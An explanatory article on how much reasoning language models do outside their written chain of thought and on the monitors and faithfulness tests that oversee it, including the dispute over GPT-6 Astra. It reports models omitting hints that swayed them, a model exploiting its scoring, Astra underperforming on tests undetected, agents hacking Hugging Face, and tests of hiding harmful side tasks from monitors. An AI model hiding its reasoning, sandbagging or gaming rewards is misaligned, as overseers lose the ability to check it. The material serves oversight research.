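Strangely, adding a list of numbers to a prompt can help a model recall when Tesla died. Researchers call such additions filler tokens. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman had earlier found that these tokens helped only models specially trained to use them, but Greenblatt found in 2025 that recent models benefit without such training.

Baherwani and colleagues studied the effect in 13 models, using three tasks. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers, count the variables that a short piece of code assigns values to, and solve arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) - (15 % 7)) * 2, where % means the remainder after division. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting, the Fibonacci sequence, animal names and rows of dots. The filler was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain a clue to any particular answer.

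Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. The comparison across all 13 models used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. It covered only two of the tasks, leaving out variable counting because most of the models were already close to perfect at it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the filler.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
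| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
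| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

\* The researchers couldn't start this model's replies themselves, so they couldn't reliably prevent written working.

The 30-point jump for Opus 4.6 is probably not real. That model wrote out its working in about 90% of its replies to the filler prompt, and the score covers only the rest. Differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table could easily be due to chance. None of the seven models with public weights (the bottom seven rows) gained more than 1.5 points on nested arithmetic, although four gained at least three points on multiplication.

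No filler was best for every model. Counting worked best for Opus 4.5 but did nothing for Qwen3-235B, which did better with other fillers. Animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero, because the model wrote at great length instead of giving short answers. The effect of filler also depended on how many solved examples the prompt included. In one series of tests, 13 of the 17 fillers lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt had ten.

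In another experiment, fillers also helped Opus 4.5 satisfy a simple hidden condition alongside its main task.

Training did not strengthen the effect. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, the model came to use certain fillers much more than others, but gained no lasting advantage from them. They also rewarded it for answering one question while discouraging it from reasoning openly about that question, to see whether it would hide the reasoning in its written work on a different question. The model never did this, and exploited the scoring instead.

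### Where the gain comes from

The obvious explanation is that fillers let the model do more computation. In the grid of tokens and layers, each filler token adds a column, and the network can use what it computes there when it processes later tokens. Like a longer question, filler allows more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model might use the extra columns to explore several candidate answers at once, though they have no direct evidence of this.

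Some of their results fit this explanation. Fillers placed after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, while the same fillers placed before it added only 1.6. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the computation at fillers placed before the question can't use any information from it.

The researchers used activation patching to compare two fillers on the variable-counting task in Qwen3-235B, where animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped little. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers, but at one layer replaced the activations at the filler tokens with those from a run with animal names. Doing this at any tested layer from 0 to 30 restored more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. Patching at layer 50 restored 54%, and patching from layer 70 on slightly reduced accuracy. Patching a single token did not help.

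The result for the lowest layers is less informative than it looks, because at layer 0 the activations are little more than the vectors for the words themselves. Replacing them is almost the same as putting animal names in the prompt. The decline at higher layers is more informative because it suggests that by about layer 70 the rest of the network has already taken in the information it uses from the filler, so replacing the filler's activations with better ones is too late to help.

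They also trained probes, small classifiers used to look for a chosen fact in activations, to predict the correct answer from the average activation at the filler tokens. Guessing would score 20%. At layer 75, the probe scored 70% with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler. Information about the answer evidently builds up at the animal names, where a monitor that reads activations might find it, but the probe can't show that the model uses it.

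One experiment contradicts the idea that filler tokens always provide extra computation. On multiplication problems with no solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% right without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. When the researchers blocked the filler tokens from reading anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have been multiplying at those tokens, because it had no access there to the numbers in the question. The filler may have helped by changing how the model divided its attention among the other tokens, or by moving the answer further from the question.

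A higher score with fillers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model did hidden work in them. Blocking attention from the fillers to the question, as in this experiment, is a direct way to check. Doing so requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with public weights.

### No-CoT ability in minutes of human work

Multiplication scores are a poor guide to how much planning a model could do silently. Some researchers therefore measure no-CoT ability in units of time. They collect problems of varying difficulty, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and have the model answer immediately. The model succeeds less often on problems that would take a person longer, and its no-CoT time horizon is the solving time at which its success rate falls to 50%.

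In late 2025, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, and found that the best models' horizons had been doubling about every nine months. He had a model estimate how long each problem would take a person, so the minutes are approximate. If that trend continued, the best model in September 2026 would have a horizon of about seven minutes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month and measured about 30 minutes. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) says that Astra's general ability would have suggested five to nine minutes. If the two sets of tests are comparable, Astra was about two doublings, or a year and a half, ahead of the trend.

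Some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training, and AISI warned that this could have inflated its estimate. AISI also had little time for testing. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with written reasoning switched off.

The 30-minute figure, even if accurate, would not mean that Astra can silently plan half an hour's worth of sabotage. It comes from math problems with short answers, and a 50% success rate would be a poor basis for a plan that has to work the first time. Redwood Research would prefer tests of the most worrying abilities, such as undermining oversight, and an inspector would learn more from those.

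No-CoT ability is only one influence on how well people can oversee a model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened, and has since tracked them in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

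### Better prediction and less need to write

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers measure its progress by its loss, the average of -log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

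Pretraining directly rewards unwritten computation. If a document contains "226 - 68 = 158", the model has to predict "158" with very little computation and without writing any intermediate steps. People also leave out steps when they write, so to predict the last line of a proof that skips some algebra, a model has to do the algebra itself. A model with lower loss has become better at this unwritten computation, among other things.

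In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

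Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

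*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by draganover, gathers evidence that perplexity after pretraining is strongly correlated with the finished model's ability without a written chain of thought (no-CoT ability). There is good reason to think the link is causal, though the correlation alone wouldn't prove much, since newer models tend to be better at everything. draganover asks all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to no-CoT time horizons in their own models, as OpenAI has done. A developer that knew this relationship could estimate a model's no-CoT ability before finishing its training.

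### Running the same layers again

A developer can also increase a model's unwritten computation by changing its architecture. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it chooses a token.

An ordinary transformer with 40 layers runs each layer once per token, in order. A looped one might run layers 1 to 10 once, layers 11 to 30 four times, and layers 31 to 40 once. After each of the first three rounds, the residual stream goes back into layer 11. After the fourth, it goes on to layer 31. Each token then passes through 10 + 4 × 20 + 10 = 100 layers, but the model needs less memory than an ordinary one with 100 layers because it stores the weights of only 40. The extra rounds still take computing time.

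Looping could help with two-step questions, where an ordinary model often identifies the intermediate answer, such as Texas, too late to use it. In a looped model, the vector for Texas goes back to the first layer of the block, and the next round can retrieve Austin. A loop does automatically what experimenters did by hand when they copied activations from a later layer to an earlier one. A looped model can also use the same addition circuit several times in a row.

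In *Scaling up test-time compute with latent reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model of this kind with two opening layers, a block of four layers and two closing layers. Running the block 32 times gives 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers of serial depth from eight layers of weights.

Between rounds, a looped transformer passes on its whole vector instead of choosing a token, which can carry only about 17 bits. Training can also adjust that vector finely, because it can trace errors back through every round. The model still has to choose a token after its last round, whereas Coconut and CODI pass vectors from one step to the next in place of words. How much looping harms monitoring therefore depends largely on the number of rounds. Doubling the depth lets the model take twice as many steps between written tokens, and multiplying it by 100 would let it do in one pass what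 used to take 100 tokens.

### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, just before Astra's release, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, an article in The Information, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. A person who knew about Astra's development told The Information that the technique improved performance, but that less of the thinking of Astra and similar models would be visible. The article added that this wasn't necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself.

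Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He assumed from the article that Astra did only a limited amount of looping and still depended on written reasoning. He worried more about what would happen if OpenAI or a competitor kept adding rounds until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had recently helped investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

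Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this number is reassuring because GPT-4 couldn't get far in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Several critics softened their views. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed.

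If Pachocki's reply is accurate, Astra does not run through dozens of rounds before each word. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has never published GPT-4's depth. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. The reply also leaves open how much a model can do at a given depth. If AISI's estimate is even roughly right, Astra can do far more unwritten reasoning than GPT-4 could, and twice the depth seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

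Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki acknowledged in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned whether looped transformers have anything to do with hidden chains of thought in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

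*Astra is hard to monitor* is more sceptical. It argues that the drop is too large for the trend in capabilities to explain, so something else must have changed, and looping is one possibility. It also points out that OpenAI's explanation, better pretraining, would be worse news because the drop would be harder to reverse. A developer can remove loops from its next model, but it can't easily undo the effect of better pretraining on monitorability without giving up some of the model's ability.

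The two explanations are hard to separate because loops could themselves lower a model's loss. A study that credited the whole change to lower perplexity might therefore credit part of the loops' effect to pretraining. OpenAI's November 2026 paper lists some architectural changes among the things that improve no-CoT reasoning. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model, one with loops and one without, and compare their no-CoT scores at the same perplexity.

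### Reporting depth to outsiders

People argued about Astra mostly on social media, without knowing how the model worked. Redwood Research published its proposal nine days after The Information's article. Most of the proposal is about how developers could give outsiders better evidence without revealing their designs.

It asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, the longest chain of steps a model can take without writing anything readable. They would express it as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights, calculated by the same method. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was also a multiple, but GPT-4's depth is secret. An outside evaluator would confirm the numbers without needing to see the architecture, perhaps by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable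 as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never plans to release.

Measuring depth misses some risks, such as two copies of a model sharing stored activations directly, which could let them exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little depth. Redwood Research therefore suggests also comparing a model's no-CoT ability with its overall ability. The two normally rise together. If a new architecture raised overall ability a little but no-CoT ability a lot, compared with past models, that would suggest it had moved reasoning out of the text.

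It also recommends that companies stress-test their models and let outside experts check the results, for instance every six months. In the toughest of these tests, the company would train a model to carry out a harmful side task without revealing the task in its chain of thought, then see whether monitors still caught it.

Some of this would extend commitments that developers have already endorsed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

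## Testing whether the written steps are the ones the model used

Serial depth and no-CoT scores show how much a model could work out without writing, but not whether the steps it does write led to its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a readable explanation of adding by carrying the one, but that was not how it had added.

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that computation in full, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They add something to the question that will sway the model and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Or they check whether the answer is present in the activations before the chain of thought states it.

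### Planting a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early and influential hint test that Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They put example questions in the prompt whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

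Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, on models trained to reason at length. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different option. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours A, or code that appears to grade the answers and accepts only A. When the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

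Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The admission rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The rate was lowest for hints suggesting that the model had already given a certain answer (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to someone's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies, so an auditor who sees only the replies will miss most of them.

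These admission rates depend on the model, the set of hints and the scoring method, so comparing them across studies can be misleading. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways: with keywords, with a combination of keywords and AI judges, and with Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge. The overall rate ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's study.

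### What an admission rate means

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, then asks them again with a hint toward an option the model didn't choose. The model switches to the hinted option on 300 of them. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, the tester also repeats the questions without a hint, and the model switches to that same option on 60. The hint therefore caused about 240 of the 300 switches. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 72 of the 300 cases, so the estimated rate at which the model mentions a hint that changed its answer is 72/240, or 30%.

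This calculation assumes that all 72 mentions came from the 240 cases where the hint made the difference. But the model may have mentioned the hint in some of the 60 cases where it would have switched anyway. If it did so in all 60, only 12 mentions came from the other 240, and the true rate is 12/240, or 5%.

Fu, Li and colleagues prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) that the true rate can lie anywhere in this range. If m is the share of switched answers that mention the hint (here 0.24) and R is the share of switches the hint caused (0.8), the rate is between (m + R − 1)/R, or zero if that is negative, and m/R, or one if that is greater than one. The range narrows with questions on which the model rarely switches by chance, because R is then close to 1 and both ends approach m. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow it. The choice between the two ends can reverse a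 conclusion. In one of their experiments, extra training raised a model's score by 12.45 points when they used the upper end and lowered it by 6.22 when they used the lower.

Even at the upper figure of 30%, someone reading these chains would have found no mention of the hint in 70% of the cases where it changed the answer. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the model's written steps are false, or how often it would hide a plan to cheat. The model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. A mention doesn't prove that the model used the hint either, since it may have considered the hint and rejected it.

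A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used the steps it wrote. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that the hint often nudges the model as it works through the problem, perhaps by making it slightly more likely to accept an argument for C, and that the chain is not a story made up afterwards. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava similarly distinguish incomplete accounts from unfaithful ones. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Allowing the models more computation when they answered raised the share of hints they mentioned to as much as 90%.

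An inspector could also ask the model whether it used a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models rarely mention hints unprompted but acknowledge them when asked. However, requiring models to report hints also produced false reports.

### Editing the steps

Researchers can use a hint test to look for something missing from the text, or an editing test to check whether the model depends on what is there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced several editing tests, using Claude models.

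Suppose the question is how far a train goes if it travels at 60 km/h for two hours and then covers another 30 km. The model writes "60 × 2 = 120" and "120 + 30 = 150", and answers 150. The tester can make four kinds of change:

- Cut the chain after the first step, or before it, and ask for the answer. If the model still says 150, it didn't need the rest.
- Change 120 to 140 and let the model continue. If it relies on the written number, it should now answer 170.
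- Reword the steps without changing their meaning. If the answer changes, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
- Replace the steps with dots. If the answer stays right, the model may have needed the extra tokens but not what they said, as with the filler tokens in the previous section.

Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written steps for some tasks and hardly at all for others. They also reworded the steps to test whether the original wording contained a hidden code, and found little sign of one. The more of the chain they reworded, the more often the model ended up with its original answer, so the reworded steps seem to have had the same effect as the originals. If there had been a code, rewording the first half of a chain would have destroyed it, and the model would have had to start its reasoning again.

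Models relied more on their written steps as they grew to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and less as they grew further, possibly because the smallest models can't use the steps well and the largest don't need them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test on other models because the original result came from a single family. As the paper's title suggests, a test that counts unchanged answers may partly measure how good the model is at the task, since a model that already knows the answer will keep it when the steps are removed.

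An auditor often has just one transcript to judge. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to this case by cutting the chain after each step in turn. If a ten-step chain already gives its final answer when cut after step four, the method counts the last six steps as unfaithful. This seems too harsh, because those six steps could be a genuine check that confirmed the answer, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total.

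An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret because the model may have another route to the same answer, as can happen when researchers delete parts of a network. Barez and colleagues suggest that this is why removing a step often makes so little difference. A changed answer is ambiguous too, since the edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that it disrupts the model's processing. At best, a changed answer shows that the model used the step, but the model may have used something else as well.

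Some mismatches between the written steps and the ones the model used are visible without editing the chain. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, when it was 13, and then used 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would have given the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside those steps.

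### When the answer first appears

If a model has reached its answer before it starts writing, the written steps can't be how it got there. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested for this in two reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At points throughout each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the answer from the activations so far. They also stopped the model and made it answer immediately, as in Lanham's cutting test. Finally, they had a monitor, another language model, read the text so far and report which answer it indicated, if any.

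The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

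Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose over a chain. A value near zero means that the two rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The two values were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of its text lagged behind its activations.

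On a factual question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. But an early answer in the activations can change. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

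Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family had the answer available earlier in the chain of thought. This fits Lanham's result, because a model with more knowledge has less to work out in writing.

Phrases such as "wait" or "aha" had some connection to the model's unwritten computation. In chains where the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that, the researchers found about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or changes of direction per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other chains. But such phrases didn't reliably occur near a change in the probe's prediction, so an inspector can't use them to find when a model changed its answer.

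Decisions to act can also form early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as an outside program. In some cases the probe predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the model's activations along the direction the probe had found, which reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test. When a decision flipped, the model often gave reasons for the new choice in its chain of thought. In those cases, an auditor who read only the text would have seen a sensible case for a decision that the experimenters had imposed.

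In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about arithmetic. They gave nine models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and trained probes to read each variable's value from the activations. The table gives the best accuracy any probe achieved on this type of problem with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Each variable's value is a single digit.

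| Variable | Additions or subtractions needed | Best accuracy before the chain begins | Best accuracy during the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The model evidently hadn't calculated A when it started writing. Its activations only began to represent each value a few tokens before it wrote that value. When a problem contained a variable that didn't affect the answer, the probes never read that variable's value with more than 44% accuracy, so the model apparently didn't calculate it.

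Kudo and colleagues checked these findings on a simpler type of problem with two calculations by copying activations from one problem into another. Replacing the activations at the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing those at the original question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent place where the text gave the number used in that step.

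The two sets of results are compatible. DeepSeek-R1 could recall the answer to a factual question in one pass, while Qwen2.5-7B couldn't do two or three small calculations in a row without writing. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler task might give a different result. A stronger model might too, since the models they tested date from 2024 and have at most 34 billion parameters, and some current models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing anything. The prompts in their study also contained three solved examples showing the models how to lay out the steps.

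### Whether an incomplete account is good enough

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that a chain of thought isn't an explanation. They think one is trustworthy only if the reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it includes everything relevant that influenced the answer. They doubt that transformers can meet the last condition, because a network works along many paths at once and a written argument follows one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used two paths to add 36 and 59.

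"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The estimate was 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, and 16 of 42 among medical papers. Part of the concern is who relies on the written reasoning. A doctor who reads a convincing argument for a diagnosis may not realise that the model based the diagnosis on something else.

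Others argue that this standard is too high. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that Turpin's experiment rules out only the naive view that everything affecting the answer passes through the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the text contains enough information for a monitor to do its job. METR sees a chain of thought as a scratchpad and expects it to be most informative when a model needs a scratchpad.

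To test this, METR replaced the usual hints with 131 clues, many of which took some work to use. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were math problems with whole-number answers, and without a clue the model had failed each one ten times out of ten. It could hardly guess such an answer, so if it got one right, it must have used the clue. This avoids the problem of chance switches in the invented test above.

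METR looked at 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B were given clues they couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which the model might have neither shown its work on the clue nor mentioned using it.

METR reached this number with a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which written reasoning passes if it contains the clue's calculation, even if it gives a false account of where the calculation came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to say that it used a clue, the models weren't reliable even when the clues were complex.

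The written calculation may be enough for a monitor to tell that a model used a clue. METR showed OpenAI's o3 the problems and the chains of thought, but not the clues, and asked it to identify the solutions that had relied on a clue. It caught 99.3% of them and correctly cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. It did almost as well, at 99%, on clues so easy that the model solving the problem didn't have to write anything to use them. A likely reason is that a chain of thought looks suspicious when the model struggles with a hard problem and then suddenly produces the right number, whether or not it mentions a clue.

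Those rates would still produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 runs used a clue, such a monitor would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag nearly 3,800 honest runs, and someone would have to check every flagged run.

METR also had to instruct the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That instruction may have made the models more open about using them. METR had outside experts spend 119 hours on prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning. It reports that its results held up against modest efforts to do this, but prompting is a weaker test than training a model to hide its reasoning.

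The disagreement is largely about what the written reasoning is for. A security team that wants to detect sabotage can work with an incomplete account if the sabotage takes some planning, and METR has good evidence for this. Barez and colleagues are right about a hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis. The hospital needs a complete account. METR's results don't show that it would get one, and the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't.

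### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read a model's chain of thought with monitors that see only its actions and final answers. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some, the model is given a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint affected the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task that had no honest solution.

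The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. The simplest version multiplies the two shares, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. Fu and colleagues report that, in the tests with hints, OpenAI's formula uses the upper end of the possible range for the share caught, so those scores may be too high.

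In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. They also gained more from extra time to reason about what they had read. One exception was a test of whether monitors could detect a model telling users what they wanted to hear, on which they did very badly.

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models and compared them at equal ability. The largest used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computation to produce each answer and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain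 because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also helped. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the reasoning behind it, apparently because the reasoning included information that the model left out of its reply to the user.

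In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in two of its large training runs, and improved it at first. It warned that much larger runs might be different. Its more recent findings, including GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform on tests without detection, are less reassuring. OpenAI compared the text only with behaviour, whereas Boppana and colleagues compared it with activations. They found that on easy questions, the answer could be read from the activations before it appeared in the text.

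### When to rely on the text

The evidence so far favours reading a model's written reasoning when a task takes several dependent steps, and a 2026 replication suggests this still holds for newer models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot and Yixiong Hao gave 11 models from six families hints toward wrong answers. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted option more often than it did with no hint, and the increase ranged from 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS 120B) to 38 (GPT-5.5). With hints that the model had to calculate, the largest increase was 5 points.

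An inspector can't tell from the task alone whether a model needs written steps. Dhoot and Hao found that most of the models they tested needed them to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. GPT-OSS 120B needed them for almost every task. An inspector should therefore run the no-CoT test on the model in question, using tasks close to the behaviour of concern.

Even when the models could have worked out a hint without writing down the steps, they left their use of it out of their written reasoning less than 30% of the time. This is good news, but Dhoot and Hao point out that it reflects a tendency that training a model against a monitor could remove.

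The written reasoning is much weaker evidence about anything that can influence an answer in one step, such as a professor's opinion, a patient's sex or an early decision to call a tool. An inspector can often test for a suspected influence without reading the reasoning, by changing that detail of the input and running the model again. This works only for influences the inspector can think of and change, so it can't reveal something the model has inferred for itself, such as that it is being tested. To find that, the inspector has to look at the activations.

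## Probing activations for a chosen piece of information

An inspector can look for one property in a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier like those used in several experiments above. The property could be whether the model takes a conversation to be a test, or whether it has identified Texas while answering the Dallas question. The inspector has to choose the property in advance and supply examples to train the probe. This training doesn't change the model.

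### Training a probe

To look for Texas, an inspector could write a few hundred questions like the Dallas one, half about cities in Texas (labelled 1) and half about cities elsewhere (labelled 0). They would run the model on each question and save the activations from one layer at one token, such as the last. A linear probe turns each saved vector h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), turns any number x into one between 0 and 1. If h were just (0.31, -1.07, 0.02), with w = (2, -1, 0.5) and b = -1, then w · h + b would be 0.70 and the probability of Texas would be 67%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For a property with several values, such as a digit, the probe has a set of weights for each value and picks the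 value with the highest score.

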